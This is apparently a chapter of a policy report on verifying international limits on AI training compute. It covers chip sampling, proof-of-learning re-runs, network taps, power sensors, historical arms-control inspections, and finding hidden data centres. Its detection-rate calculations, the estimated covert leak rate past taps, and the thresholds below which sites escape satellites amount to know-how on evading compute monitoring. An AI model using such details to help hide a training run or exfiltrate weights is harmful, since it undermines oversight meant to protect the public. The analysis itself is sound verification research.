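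The example assumes the chips work at full speed, which favours the violator. At the 35% utilisation Meta achieved with Llama 3.1, the run would occupy about 110,000 chips and a sample of 21 would be enough.

Weights that a chip logged before the run reached H are not incriminating, because the developer could have stopped training at that point. Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs of at least 2H, so inspecting the 62 chips would reliably detect a run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. To cover every run from 10²⁶ FLOP upwards, the verifier would set H at 5 × 10²⁵, inspect 125 chips a month and ask developers to account for any run above H.

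Shavit also estimated how many inspectors a worldwide scheme would need. With ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and training runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP, inspectors would have to examine roughly 232,000 chips a year. Shavit assumed that each inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, a pace nobody has tested. The scheme would then need about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the IAEA had in 2021. With a higher threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and ten million H100s, it would need only eight at the same pace.

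The register and the firmware are likely to cause more trouble than the staffing. The formula covers only chips the verifier knows about and that can log their work. By 2023, manufacturers had sold hundreds of thousands without the necessary security features. AI chips also run other programs, such as climate models. Shavit knew of no reliable way for firmware to recognise training, so owners would have to exempt some chips, at least at first. The guarantee would then apply only to the chips each owner had enrolled.

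### Re-running part of the training

A transcript is useful only if the verifier can tell a real one from an invented one. Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original, so Shavit instead borrows from *proof-of-learning*, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021 as a way for developers to prove that they had trained a model. The verifier first checks that the starting weights look random. It then picks several pairs of neighbouring intermediate models. For each pair, it starts from the earlier model, repeats the training steps between the two on the recorded data, and compares the result with the later model. Chips introduce small random differences, so the verifier accepts any result within a set distance of the later model.

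Suppose a transcript of Llama 3.1 405B has 1,000 segments and the verifier re-runs 20 of them, or 2% of the original work. A cluster of 1,000 H100s with the same 35% utilisation would finish in about 25 days. If a tenth of the segments were false, the verifier would catch at least one of them 88% of the time. If only one in a hundred were false, that would drop to 18%. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend combining re-runs with tests that need little compute and that the verifier can apply to every segment.

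The re-runs would take place on a *trusted cluster*, a small set of chips that both sides have vetted and that has no outside connection. The developer first files hashes of the transcript, which commit it to a single version. Later, the developer loads the real data and weights into the cluster, which checks them against the hashes, repeats the chosen segments and reports only whether they passed.

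Researchers had defeated the early proof-of-learning protocols by 2022. Those protocols were meant to stop outsiders from claiming someone else's model. Shavit's version has to withstand a stronger opponent, a dishonest developer who has the true transcript and might spend more on producing a false one than the original run cost. Shavit left the design of a secure protocol as an open problem.

Later work has narrowed the problem. In 2023 Dami Choi and colleagues proposed that developers use verifiably random starting weights and data order, and that verifiers test whether each intermediate model has "memorised" the data it saw most recently, as a genuinely trained model should. According to Baker and colleagues, these are powerful defences, but experiments on them have been limited and nobody has proved that they are sufficient. Developers also cannot fix a random data order in advance when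 the model generates its own data during training, as in some reinforcement learning. These tests therefore cover this kind of training least well, and developers have been expanding it.

Exact repetition has advanced further for running finished models than for training them. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (Cankaya, 2026) reports reproducing the output of Qwen3 4B, a four-billion-parameter model, bit for bit, using software that emulates the order in which the original chips added their numbers. DeepSeek has published code that makes its V4 model's output repeatable in commercial service. If the developer records details such as the chip type, software versions and how many requests it processed together, a verifier could repeat the work exactly, without having to allow for random differences.

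Training uses many more chips than answering users does, and those chips exchange results at every step. In a discussion of the overview, one critic argued that repeating training exactly would force companies to rebuild and freeze their entire software stack. Cankaya replied that repeatable results are already normal when models answer users, and suggested verifying that work first and testing finished models until training verification is ready. The evidence supports Cankaya's claim about answering users. It does not settle whether exact repetition of training would require these software changes, and that question matters more for an agreement based on training compute.

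An imperfect test may still deter false declarations. A developer has to commit to a transcript before it knows which tests the verifier will use, and Shavit compares this to the IAEA's practice of keeping some of its detection methods secret. If developers must store transcripts for years, verifiers can also examine old ones with newer methods. A company that files a false transcript would therefore risk someone finding a better test while the records last. One drawback is storage, since each intermediate model can take up terabytes.

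### Checking traffic instead of chips

Because Shavit's scheme needs firmware that today's chips lack, several designs from 2026 monitor the cables without modifying the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which the verifier uses *network taps*, devices that copy the data passing through a cable, on every link between a data centre and the outside world.

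Each tap hashes the traffic and sends the verifier only the hashes. The developer stores the traffic itself. Later the verifier picks some hashes at random and requires the developer to produce the matching records. The developer loads them into a sealed facility, where a computer checks them against the hashes and repeats the work that supposedly produced the records. A record that is missing or has a different hash fails at once.

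Rival governments are unlikely to trust the same computer chip, because a manufacturer can hide a flaw too small for inspectors to find. The design therefore relies on optical splitters, which use two strands of glass fibre to divide a light signal into two identical copies. The developer uses one copy to confirm that the verifier's tap sends out only hashes. The verifier uses another to confirm that the developer has not altered the hashes on the way. Each side needs to trust only its own electronics and the glass, which both can inspect.

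The number of challenges does not depend on the amount of traffic. If a share m of all records is false, the chance that k random challenges expose at least one is:

1 − (1 − m)^k

If 0.1% of records are false, each challenge has a 0.999 chance of selecting a true record. The chance that 3,200 challenges all select true records is 0.999^3,200, or about 4%, so they have a 96% chance of exposing the misreporting. Cankaya and colleagues give this figure, which holds whether the data centre produced a million records or a trillion. If only 0.01% of records were false, the same number of challenges would have a 27% chance of exposing the misreporting, and the verifier would need about 32,000 to reach 96%.

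A single hidden training run could involve an even smaller share of the traffic. The paper's worst-case estimate for a cluster of 100,000 chips is 40 gigabytes of outgoing traffic a second. The finished weights of a large model might take up one terabyte, or 25 seconds of that traffic, which is about 0.001% of a month's total. If the records are of equal size, 3,200 random challenges spread over the month would have only about a 3% chance of finding any part of the transfer. Random challenges are therefore better suited to exposing habitual misreporting than a single event, which they would probably miss. As a partial remedy, Cankaya's overview suggests that the developer label traffic by type so that the verifier can direct its challenges at particular types, such as large file transfers. The sealed facility would also check the labels.

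Storing the records is affordable. The same cluster would produce an estimated 1,260 petabytes of stored traffic a year, which would fill about €22.5 million worth of hard drives, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. This is intended as a pessimistic upper limit, because it assumes that every token is wrapped in its own 200-byte package and that nothing is compressed.

Two limits matter more than the cost. Taps at the edge of a data centre record what enters and leaves, so they can make it hard to take out the results of a hidden run, but they cannot show that no such run took place. Small random variations in a model's output can also carry hidden information past the taps. For a fully used cluster of 200,000 chips, the estimated worst-case leak is about 40 megabits a second, enough to move a one-terabyte model in under three days. Reproducing the model's outputs exactly would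 largely close that gap, which is one reason researchers are working on it.

Auditing training this way would be harder than auditing a commercial chatbot service. The chips in a training run exchange huge amounts of data, and that traffic never crosses the building's outer cable. A verifier could put the whole training cluster inside one monitored perimeter, or tap the much faster internal links and record random samples. Cankaya's overview treats both as unsolved engineering problems. A run spread over several data centres adds long-distance links that are hard to secure, and each site would have to account for all the traffic on them.

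### Measurements from outside

The chip-hour balance assumes that chips were idle when their owner declared them idle, and none of these methods shows this directly. Power meters and other sensors could provide direct evidence, and Baker and colleagues describe three ways of using them.

In the first, the verifier meters each server to count the hours its chips were active, then assumes that the developer did its declared work efficiently. If the declared work should have taken 50 million chip-hours and the chips were active for 80 million, the developer has 30 million to explain. In the second, the verifier estimates the number of operations from the electricity used:

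operations = energy used × operations per unit of energy

In the third, the verifier compares the pattern of power use over time with the pattern that the declared work should produce.

All three depend on knowing how a given program behaves on a given chip. Utilisation can range from below 1% to about 90%. Energy per operation changes with number format, data movement, clock speed and temperature, and Meta saw the speed of Llama 3 training vary by 1–2% with the time of day. If verifiers could convert energy to operations only to within 10%, the margin at the hypothetical data centre whose chips supplied 194 million chip-hours in a quarter would be 19 million chip-hours. At Meta's utilisation, this is 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice the EU's notification threshold. Sensors would therefore be most useful for simpler questions, such as whether a hall of supposedly idle chips was drawing full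 power.

More sensors would reduce the error, but putting one on every chip would mean manufacturing and installing millions of them. One per rack would be much cheaper but less precise.

### What is ready, and what people have tried

Baker and colleagues divide the methods into those built into the chips, those that use separate devices and those that rely on people. The table adds site visits, which they treat as a supplement.

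| Method | How soon it could work | Main obstacle | What people have tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs built into chips | Years, unless existing features prove secure enough | Owners have unlimited physical access, and older chips may need replacing | A British pilot of confidential model tests |
| Network taps | Possibly months for services, longer for training | No complete device exists | Similar taps in stock exchanges; a software simulation of one component |
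| Power and other sensors | After more research | Converting measurements into operations | A demonstration that told training from other use |
| Partial re-running | After more research | Both sides must trust the same small cluster | Limited experiments; exact repetition of a small model's output |
| Site visits | At once, with permission | Exposure of secrets | Decades of nuclear inspection |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | At once, or nearly | A small, loyal team may keep quiet | Established programmes in finance and other fields |

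Chips that log their own work would give the clearest view of a training run but would be hard to secure. By Intel's count, researchers found 55 flaws in 2024 in the comparable security features of Intel and AMD processors. If flaws in the chips already in service could not be fixed, replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Separate devices avoid some of this difficulty because their designers can put security ahead of speed and owners can fit them to existing machines.

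Methods that rely on people need no new hardware. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 names 287 contributors, Meta's on Llama 3 names 529, and Google's on Gemini names 1,254. Any of these contributors might notice that a declaration does not match the work. A government could limit a secret run to a small vetted group, and AI will reduce the number of people a project needs, but the staff who build and maintain data centres could still be witnesses.

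Estimates of when verification methods will be ready have become more optimistic for some methods. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research, and called a mutually trusted computing facility "a tall order". They expected that inspectors could immediately begin visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. Cankaya's overview aims for a system that engineers could install within weeks or months using parts already on sale. The system would run each check on at least three separate machines, trusted respectively by the developer, the verifier and a third party, and release a result only when the machines agree, so the parties would not need one cluster that they all trust.

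That is a design goal, and the trials so far have covered only components. The UK AI Security Institute has worked with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined on confidential safety tests that used existing chip features. The German stock exchange uses 60 tap devices to record trading. Cankaya and colleagues simulated in software the part that removes hidden signals from traffic, and it handled about 39 megabits a second. A typical data-centre link carries 100 gigabits a second, a speed other researchers have reached with a reprogrammed network switch. Hausenloy and Li built an AI inspector that judged from power, memory and temperature readings whether chips were training a model. The engineering firm Amodo Design is testing whether optical splitters work at the speeds AI clusters use.

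Cankaya's overview, which covers work up to mid-2026, describes no audit of a complete training run on a working cluster. Cankaya and colleagues say their device still needs testing in hardware, and suggest that the first demonstration could use a single server. Until someone runs such trials, the detection rates in the formulas are upper limits, because they assume that no one has tampered with the equipment and that every comparison is correct.

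### Why access is rationed

Scher and Thiergart point out that more access can often make up for missing technology. An inspector who can walk through a data centre, read its logs and question its engineers needs few special devices. Governments rarely allow this much access, whether or not they intend to cheat.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, explains why two rivals may fail to agree to limit their weapons even when both would prefer an agreement to an arms race. Limits could often save them money, but each must see enough of the other's programme to be sure that it is complying. The same information may reveal weaknesses that would help the observer in a war. If one side needs more openness than the other can safely permit, they will not reach an agreement. Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in Iraq's dealings with inspectors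 after the 1991 Gulf War, in the rivalries between the world wars and in the Cold War.

The 1963 dispute over whether to allow three or seven inspections a year for secret nuclear tests shows how the problem appears in a negotiation. The Americans wanted seven, down from about 20 earlier. Khrushchev had told President Kennedy in December 1962 that he would accept two or three. He would go no higher because he regarded inspections as an opening for espionage, while the Americans valued each visit highly. If seismologists had been unable to classify 50 tremors in a year, three visits chosen at random would have had a 6% chance of finding a single secret test, and seven would have had a 14% chance. Either number would have worked only if the inspectors had good reasons for choosing where to go. The partial treaty of that August covered only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water,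 where each country could detect violations without entering the other's territory.

A secret nuclear test is one event at one place, but a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP leaves traces on tens of thousands of chips, which helps the verifier. Suppose a country has 20 data centres with 50,000 chips each, and a violator uses one of them for a hidden run. Visiting three different data centres a year would include the right one 15% of the time, and visiting seven would include it 35% of the time. Checking 62 randomly chosen chips would expose the run 90% of the time within a month. Shavit would also let owners remove the chosen chips and send them to a neutral site, so no inspector would have to enter a data centre.

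A leak is more dangerous here than in most arms inspections, because someone who copies a model's weights has the model, while someone who sees a missile still has to build one. Cankaya's overview therefore allows almost no leakage to the verifier and places the checking machines, perhaps three server racks, inside the developer's own building. It also limits how many failed checks the developer must tolerate, because a dishonest verifier could leak information one bit at a time through deliberate failures.

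Cost also makes developers reluctant to accept verification. Shavit expects them to accept an extra 1% on the price of compute much more readily than 20%, and cites arms control research suggesting that the strictest measures can make states less likely to comply. Cankaya's overview sets a similar target for verification costs of less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%.

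Engineers have yet to build and test the methods that would reveal least to an inspector, such as chip logs, hashed traffic and sealed re-runs. The methods available now, site visits and interviews, reveal the most. An agreement signed in the next year or two would therefore start with a negotiated number of visits, as the test-ban talks did. The verifier would have to use those visits for sites where other evidence had already given it reason for concern.

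## Dealing with incomplete reports and undeclared compute

An audit requires a declared run, or at least a chip that inspectors can reach. A verification body must also deal with missing reports, incomplete forms and undeclared data centres. It can't treat these gaps alike, because honest parties often cause some of them and almost never cause others.

### What a gap can show about intent

| Gap | Possible innocent cause | What would suggest concealment |
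|---|---|---|
| No filing | No staff for the job, or a belief that the rules do not apply | The party files its other reports, or had too many chips to doubt that it was covered |
| Late filing | Understaffing, war, a dispute over the form | The report arrives only after someone else has revealed the run |
| Missing fields | Poor records, trade secrets | The party has the missing figures for its own billing |
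| Repeated amendment | A careless first draft, newly found records | Corrections follow inspectors' discoveries |
| Refused access | Military or trade secrets, danger on site | The party also rejects alternatives that would protect the secret |
| Hidden site | Rare at large scale | False power contracts, chips bought through intermediaries |

Late reports are weak evidence of intent. In May 2026, inspectors found dozens of undeclared chemical munitions in Syria with the help of its new government. The government's own monthly report had not yet arrived, according to *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

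Investigators can test a false zero, but a developer that leaves the field blank has made no statement to test. Forms should therefore require developers to write "none" when they have nothing to report.

The timing of amendments matters more than their number. A company that corrects its chip-hours before anyone asks is probably fixing a mistake, while one that corrects them a week after inspectors read the power meter may be admitting only what it has to. The direction of the corrections can also help distinguish mistakes from concealment. If honest measurement errors are equally likely to be too high or too low, ten corrections would all raise the total only about once in a thousand cases. This test does not work for forgotten items, because forgetting a server hall always makes the reported total too low.

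A hidden site is strong evidence that someone wanted to hide it, but it doesn't show whom they were hiding it from. A company that bought smuggled chips may be hiding them from export-control officials and have no forbidden training run.

### Iraq: accurate accounts and a secret programme

Iraq joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and let the IAEA check its declared nuclear material. Inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad about twice a year, counted the reactor fuel and correctly found none missing. But in other buildings at the centre, which they had no routine right to enter, Iraqi scientists were working on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb.

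The programme came to light after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its weapons of mass destruction. Iraq's first declaration, that April, admitted no weapons programme. A defector and American satellite photographs then led inspectors to heavy equipment that Iraq was moving between sites by lorry. In June, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots while inspectors photographed a convoy near Fallujah. The convoy was carrying parts of calutrons, which separate uranium isotopes with large magnets. The United States had largely given up the method after the 1940s, so few analysts were looking for it.

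In July, Iraq admitted that it had been enriching uranium. It had designed its main plant, at Tarmiya, to produce about 15 kg of highly enriched uranium a year, roughly enough for one bomb. Other governments' intelligence services had missed most of this too. The *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), a study commissioned by the US Air Force, counted two nuclear sites on the American target list when the bombing began. Inspectors later identified more than 20.

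Iraq's declaration was therefore correct for the fuel it listed but badly incomplete. In response, the IAEA's governing board approved the Additional Protocol in 1997, and more than 140 states have since brought it into force. A state that accepts it reports its nuclear research, uranium mines, relevant manufacturing and every building on a nuclear site, as well as its nuclear material. Inspectors can visit a place on such a site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there, and can wipe surfaces for traces of uranium. States adopt the protocol voluntarily, so a government that wants to hide nuclear work can decline.

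An agreement on compute could copy the wider declaration by asking parties to report chip purchases and large electrical loads as well as training runs. Copying the notice period would be riskier because an operator can delete a model's weights and logs within minutes. In 2003 Iran delayed sampling at its Kalaye Electric workshop for months and renovated the building, but inspectors still found particles of highly enriched uranium. After a deletion, investigators would have to rely on records that other people hold, such as electricity bills and cloud invoices, unless chips or network taps had already stored hashes.

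### Syria: thirteen years of corrections

Syria's case shows how far inspectors can get by continuing to question a declaration they know is incomplete. Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty after a sarin attack near Damascus and submitted its initial declaration on 23 October 2013 (OPCW, 2023). It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and other countries destroyed what it shipped out.

In April 2014 the OPCW's director-general set up a Declaration Assessment Team to check whether Syria's declaration was accurate and complete. The team has since held more than 150 technical meetings and 70 interviews, made more than 40 site visits and collected more than 160 samples, according to the OPCW's *Declaration Assessment Team*. Under questioning, Syria acknowledged another production facility, four more research facilities, research on five undeclared agents and several thousand undeclared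 munitions.

| Date | Amendments so far | Issues raised | Issues still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2014 | 4 | – | – |
| January 2022 | 17 | 24 | 20 |
| June 2025 | 20 | 26 | 19 |
| September 2026 | At least 23 | 26 | 19 |

The figures come from Reuters' *UN cites concerns over possible gaps in Syria's declared chemical arms* (2014), UN News' *UN disarmament chief urges Syria to come clean on chemical weapons* (2022), UN News' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria's chemical weapons stockpile* (2025) and Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*. The last total combines the 20 amendments made under President Bashar al-Assad with the three the new government made in June 2026.

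The amendments alone did not prove deliberate concealment. Al-Bab (2020) acknowledged that oversight or poor records might explain some omissions, but the team's findings and the government's unhelpfulness made people suspect more than that. Almost three years into the process, samples had revealed four agents whose presence Syria had not adequately explained. In 2020 the team found a pure chemical warfare agent in large storage containers, which suggested undeclared production. Syria did not explain it sufficiently, and the team opened a new issue (Jakob, *Allegations of chemical weapons use in Syria*). New issues like this one partly explain why the number of open issues hardly fell.

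Syria seldom had to refuse access outright. In 2021 it failed to confirm dates for the next talks and later denied a visa to one member of the OPCW team. The OPCW would not let Syria choose the team's experts, and the United Nations recorded that Syria then refused further talks unless the team's lead technical expert was excluded. OPCW members had suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021, hoping to encourage cooperation, but Al-Bab (2021) reported that Syria became less cooperative in several ways.

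The situation changed when Assad's government fell in December 2024. By May 2026 the OPCW had information on more than 100 suspected locations beyond the 26 that Syria had declared, and its inspectors had visited more than 20. Finds that month included rockets of the type used in the 2013 attack, according to UN News' *Syria*. Syria's OPCW ambassador reported more than 70 rockets and aerial bombs, along with ingredients for sarin. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, all unfilled. In early November they identified what they believe is equipment for producing or using chemical weapons, according to Ibrahim's *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (2026).

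Syria's new government is cooperating but still has not been able to complete the country's chemical weapons declaration. It says it has handed over more than 100,000 documents, but land mines, damaged sites and records that the old government hid or destroyed have slowed the work, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. In the Aleppo area, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site after Syria had reported them to the OPCW, and the army opened an investigation. Similarly, a company that buys a rival's data centres could inherit a false inventory that it did not write.

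Persistent questioning therefore produced real admissions, but the large finds followed a change of government. An analyst quoted in Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* attributes the new access to Syria's interest in sanctions relief rather than to outside enforcement. More than twelve years passed between Syria's declaration and the finds of May 2026. Such a delay would matter more for compute, because a training run lasts months and the trained model can be copied.

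### Biological weapons: reports that nobody checks

The Biological Weapons Convention relies on voluntary openness. Since 1987 its members have been asked for yearly reports, called *confidence-building measures*, on matters such as high-security laboratories, unusual disease outbreaks and past weapons programmes. CBW Events (2025), which reports on the treaty's meetings, counted 106 reports in 2023, 113 in 2024 and 101 by mid-August 2025. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), the convention had 190 members in 2025, including two that joined that year. In 2024, a good year for reporting, about 60% of members submitted a report.

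No one verifies the reports that states submit as confidence-building measures under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). *BWC confidence-building measures*, a study based on interviews with 53 experts, describes low participation, doubts about whether the reports are complete and accurate, little analysis of them, and restricted access to many of them.

When so many members fail to report, a missing report is very weak evidence that a member is hiding something. Suppose that 5% of members are hiding something and that half of those do not file. If 40% of the honest members do not file either, a missing report raises the chance that a member is hiding something from 5% to only 6%. If just 2% of honest members fail to file, it raises the chance to 57%. A compute agreement would benefit from reminders, help with forms and published lists of who has filed, because a missing report is stronger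 evidence when fewer honest members fail to file.

A violator who understands this will file a false report. The Soviet Union submitted yearly reports from 1987 while running a large secret biological weapons programme, as President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. High filing rates are therefore useful only if someone also checks the reports.

More detailed declarations also take more work to prepare, and delegates have noted that a heavier reporting burden would probably reduce the number of reports, according to CBW Events. A compute declaration itemised enough to prevent disputes over what counts as training would be long. This should be a smaller problem for compute, since companies that can afford a run of 10²⁶ FLOP can also afford staff to report it, but it would matter if the threshold fell far enough to cover universities and small firms.

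Talks on a legally binding protocol to strengthen the convention stopped in 2001. A working group is now trying to agree on new measures, including a way to handle verification, and its last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026. By the second day of its August session, members had formally agreed on 90.6% of the draft text, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). They still disagreed about the role of consensus, among other issues, and the United States had raised questions about the phrase "legally binding".

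### Chips without an address

For AI compute, the equivalent of Iraq's secret buildings would be an undeclared data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses data from Epoch AI to estimate how much of the world's hardware outsiders can already locate. Epoch had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them, but had matched only about 3 million, or 15% of the total, to a known facility. About 12.7 million chips therefore had a known owner but no known address.

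A verifier that knows who owns a chip can ask the owner where it is. Of the other 4.5 million chips, 1.12 million are attributed to China and 3.36 million are held by a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. A million chips as fast as an H100 could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over three days if they were in one place. The untraced chips are almost certainly scattered, so a million is an upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, not an estimate of it.

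Epoch's 15% comes from a search for only the largest sites, so a treaty body with access to company records would do better. In October 2026, Epoch estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. If the untraced share stays the same, untraced computing power will keep rising with sales.

### Why small sites are hard to find

A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat often reveals it. At 10 megawatts (MW), enough for about 10,000 H100-equivalents, a data centre needs cooling towers or large chillers but can fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a tower on a building that size stands out in satellite images.

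In the table, "similar sites" are labelled data centres worldwide that are at least the size shown. The running times assume 35% utilisation, which Meta achieved with Llama 3.1.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What outsiders could see | Similar sites | Time for 10²⁵ FLOP | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Hard to conceal | – | 3 days | 33 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling unusual for the building's size | 335–1,325 | 33 days | 11 months |
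| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like a hospital's or supermarket's | 1,325–30,000 | 11 months | 9 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive; fits in a 12-metre container | 10,000–30,000 | 9 years | 91 years |

To reach a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP within a year, a violator needs about 9,000 H100-equivalents, close to the size that satellites can find. To reach 10²⁵ FLOP, it needs about 900, which could fit behind a supermarket. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten review would ban training runs above a specific level of compute, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. A hundred H100-equivalents in a shipping container could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 11 months.

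Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the evidence for the 10 MW limit is thin. It comes from one analysis, in which the researcher Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every facility above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below it, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. However, nobody in the test was trying to hide a facility, and Koopmanschap and Barten think even a deliberately concealed facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape notice.

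Inspectors could also search electricity records for undeclared data centres. Most commercial buildings use less power at night, while a busy AI data centre draws an almost constant load, but so do cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and some factories. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW, so inspectors who investigated every large, steady load would spend much of their time checking mines. Utilities would also have to share their records, and a violator with its own generators would not appear in them.

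These difficulties explain why, as thresholds fall, finding hidden capacity fails before the other parts of verification. Lowering the limit from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP gives inspectors more chips to monitor in known data centres, but they monitor each one in the same way. Tracking new chips from the factory also works one chip at a time. A smaller secret site, however, is harder to find because it stands out less from its neighbours, has fewer employees who might talk and resembles more buildings. Better training methods and faster chips will keep shrinking the site that a violator needs, and training across slow connections could let a violator divide the work among several small sites.

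### Following chips from the factory

Tracking new chips would leave fewer to find later. Few companies can make the parts. TSMC does most of the advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at these points could record each chip's serial number and follow it through testing, packaging and sale to a monitored data centre. Under the regime that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, governments would by default refuse transfers outside the system and would halt production at any factory that inspectors could not track.

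A register also needs a way to confirm that a chip is where its owner says. In 2024 Asher Brass and Onni Aarne proposed having chips answer signed messages from servers at known locations. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies within a 10-millisecond round trip must be within about 1,000 km of the server. This could show that a chip had stayed in a region, but not which building it was in. The method works only on chips with a secure identity key. An owner could also disconnect a chip and report that it had failed, so inspectors would need to see the broken hardware.

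The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Together, 140,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 24 days. A new tracking system would not find chips already sold, so it would depend on an honest initial inventory, as inspectors in Iraq and Syria did.

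### Witnesses and national intelligence

Whistleblowers can reveal a site that has no visible cooling towers. If each person who knows about a secret run independently has a 0.5% chance of reporting it, a project with 529 participants, the number of contributors Meta named for Llama 3, would have a 93% chance of being exposed. With 50 participants, the chance falls to 22%. The assumption of independence is generous, since colleagues share loyalties and fears.

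Potential witnesses also need to know what they may disclose and to whom. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the researcher had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. The three also wrote that they feared the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

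It is unclear from the public record which account is right. But the dispute shows why a compute agreement would need to name the office that receives reports, list what employees may give it and bar employers from punishing them for using it. The agreement would have to cover a data centre's electricians and cleaners as well as its researchers. These rules would do little for an employee of a government project whose own state was breaking the agreement, unless other countries offered asylum.

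Governments also have *national technical means*, their own monitoring tools, such as satellites and intercepted communications. An intelligence service may find a hidden site long before an inspection body could, but it may be unwilling to show how. Intelligence can also be wrong in both directions, as it was in Iraq. American intelligence missed most of the nuclear programme in 1991, and before the 2003 invasion the United States wrongly said Iraq had restarted it. A verification body should therefore treat a government's tip as a reason to inspect, not as a finding, and should record what its own inspectors saw.

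### When a party refuses access

The usual rule is that refusing an inspection is itself a breach, whatever the inspectors might have found. This suits a body that may not assign blame, because it can record that inspectors asked to enter a particular hall on a particular date and had not been admitted by the deadline, without deciding why. The rule also prevents a violator from benefiting by refusing entry.

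Honest parties sometimes have good reasons to refuse inspectors access to a data hall, which may hold military work or another customer's data. The agreement therefore needs alternatives, such as sending randomly chosen chips to a neutral site or letting inspectors read power meters without seeing the servers. A party that rejects every option gives better grounds for suspicion than one that rejects only the first.

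Parties can also obstruct an inspection without refusing it, as Syria did with delays over dates, visas and objections to individual experts. Each delay had an explanation, so the rule needs a fixed deadline that keeps running during disputes. If the penalty for refusing is a fine, but an inspection would lead to a guilty company losing the right to train large models, the company will refuse and pay the fine. Making the penalty for refusal equally severe solves that problem but punishes an honest company just as heavily for protecting a secret.

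Someone must also be willing to request an inspection. The chemical weapons treaty provides for *challenge inspections*, in which one member demands a short-notice visit to any site in another. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours. The treaty's negotiators intended these inspections for suspected cases of serious non-compliance, according to SIPRI, but no member requested one between 1997, when the treaty took effect, and the end of 2025. A government that demands a visit and finds nothing embarrasses itself, and it may face a demand in return. An inspection body that chose some sites at random would spare governments that risk.

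In a rented data centre, a guard who turns inspectors away may work for the landlord and be following a ministry's instructions, while the customer who ran the chips knows nothing about the visit. The agreement would therefore have to make the host state responsible for access, whoever refuses entry. This rule would not help with undiscovered data centres, because inspectors can demand entry only to a place they can identify.

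## Investigating a discrepancy without assigning blame

Once inspectors have access and find figures that do not match, they need a procedure to follow. Much of the technical literature does not provide one. Koopmanschap and Barten leave disputes to the institutions that would run an agreement, and Cankaya's overview treats the meaning of "investigation" as a partly political question and leaves it open. Baker and colleagues set out a series of increasingly severe steps. How fast a verification body should move through them depends on how often its alarms are real.

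### How many alarms are real

Suppose that a body receives 200 declarations a year, of which 2% are false. Its check catches 90% of the false declarations and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. These rates are invented. On average, the check flags 3.6 of the 4 false declarations and 9.8 of the 196 honest ones, so about 27% of its flags are correct. A flagged developer is therefore probably honest, even though the check gives the right answer about 95% of the time.

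| Change to the example | False declarations flagged | Honest declarations flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 9.8 | 27% |
| The check catches every false declaration | 4.0 | 9.8 | 29% |
| The check wrongly flags only 1% | 3.6 | 2.0 | 65% |
| Each alarm must also fail a second, equally good check | 3.2 | 0.5 | 87% |

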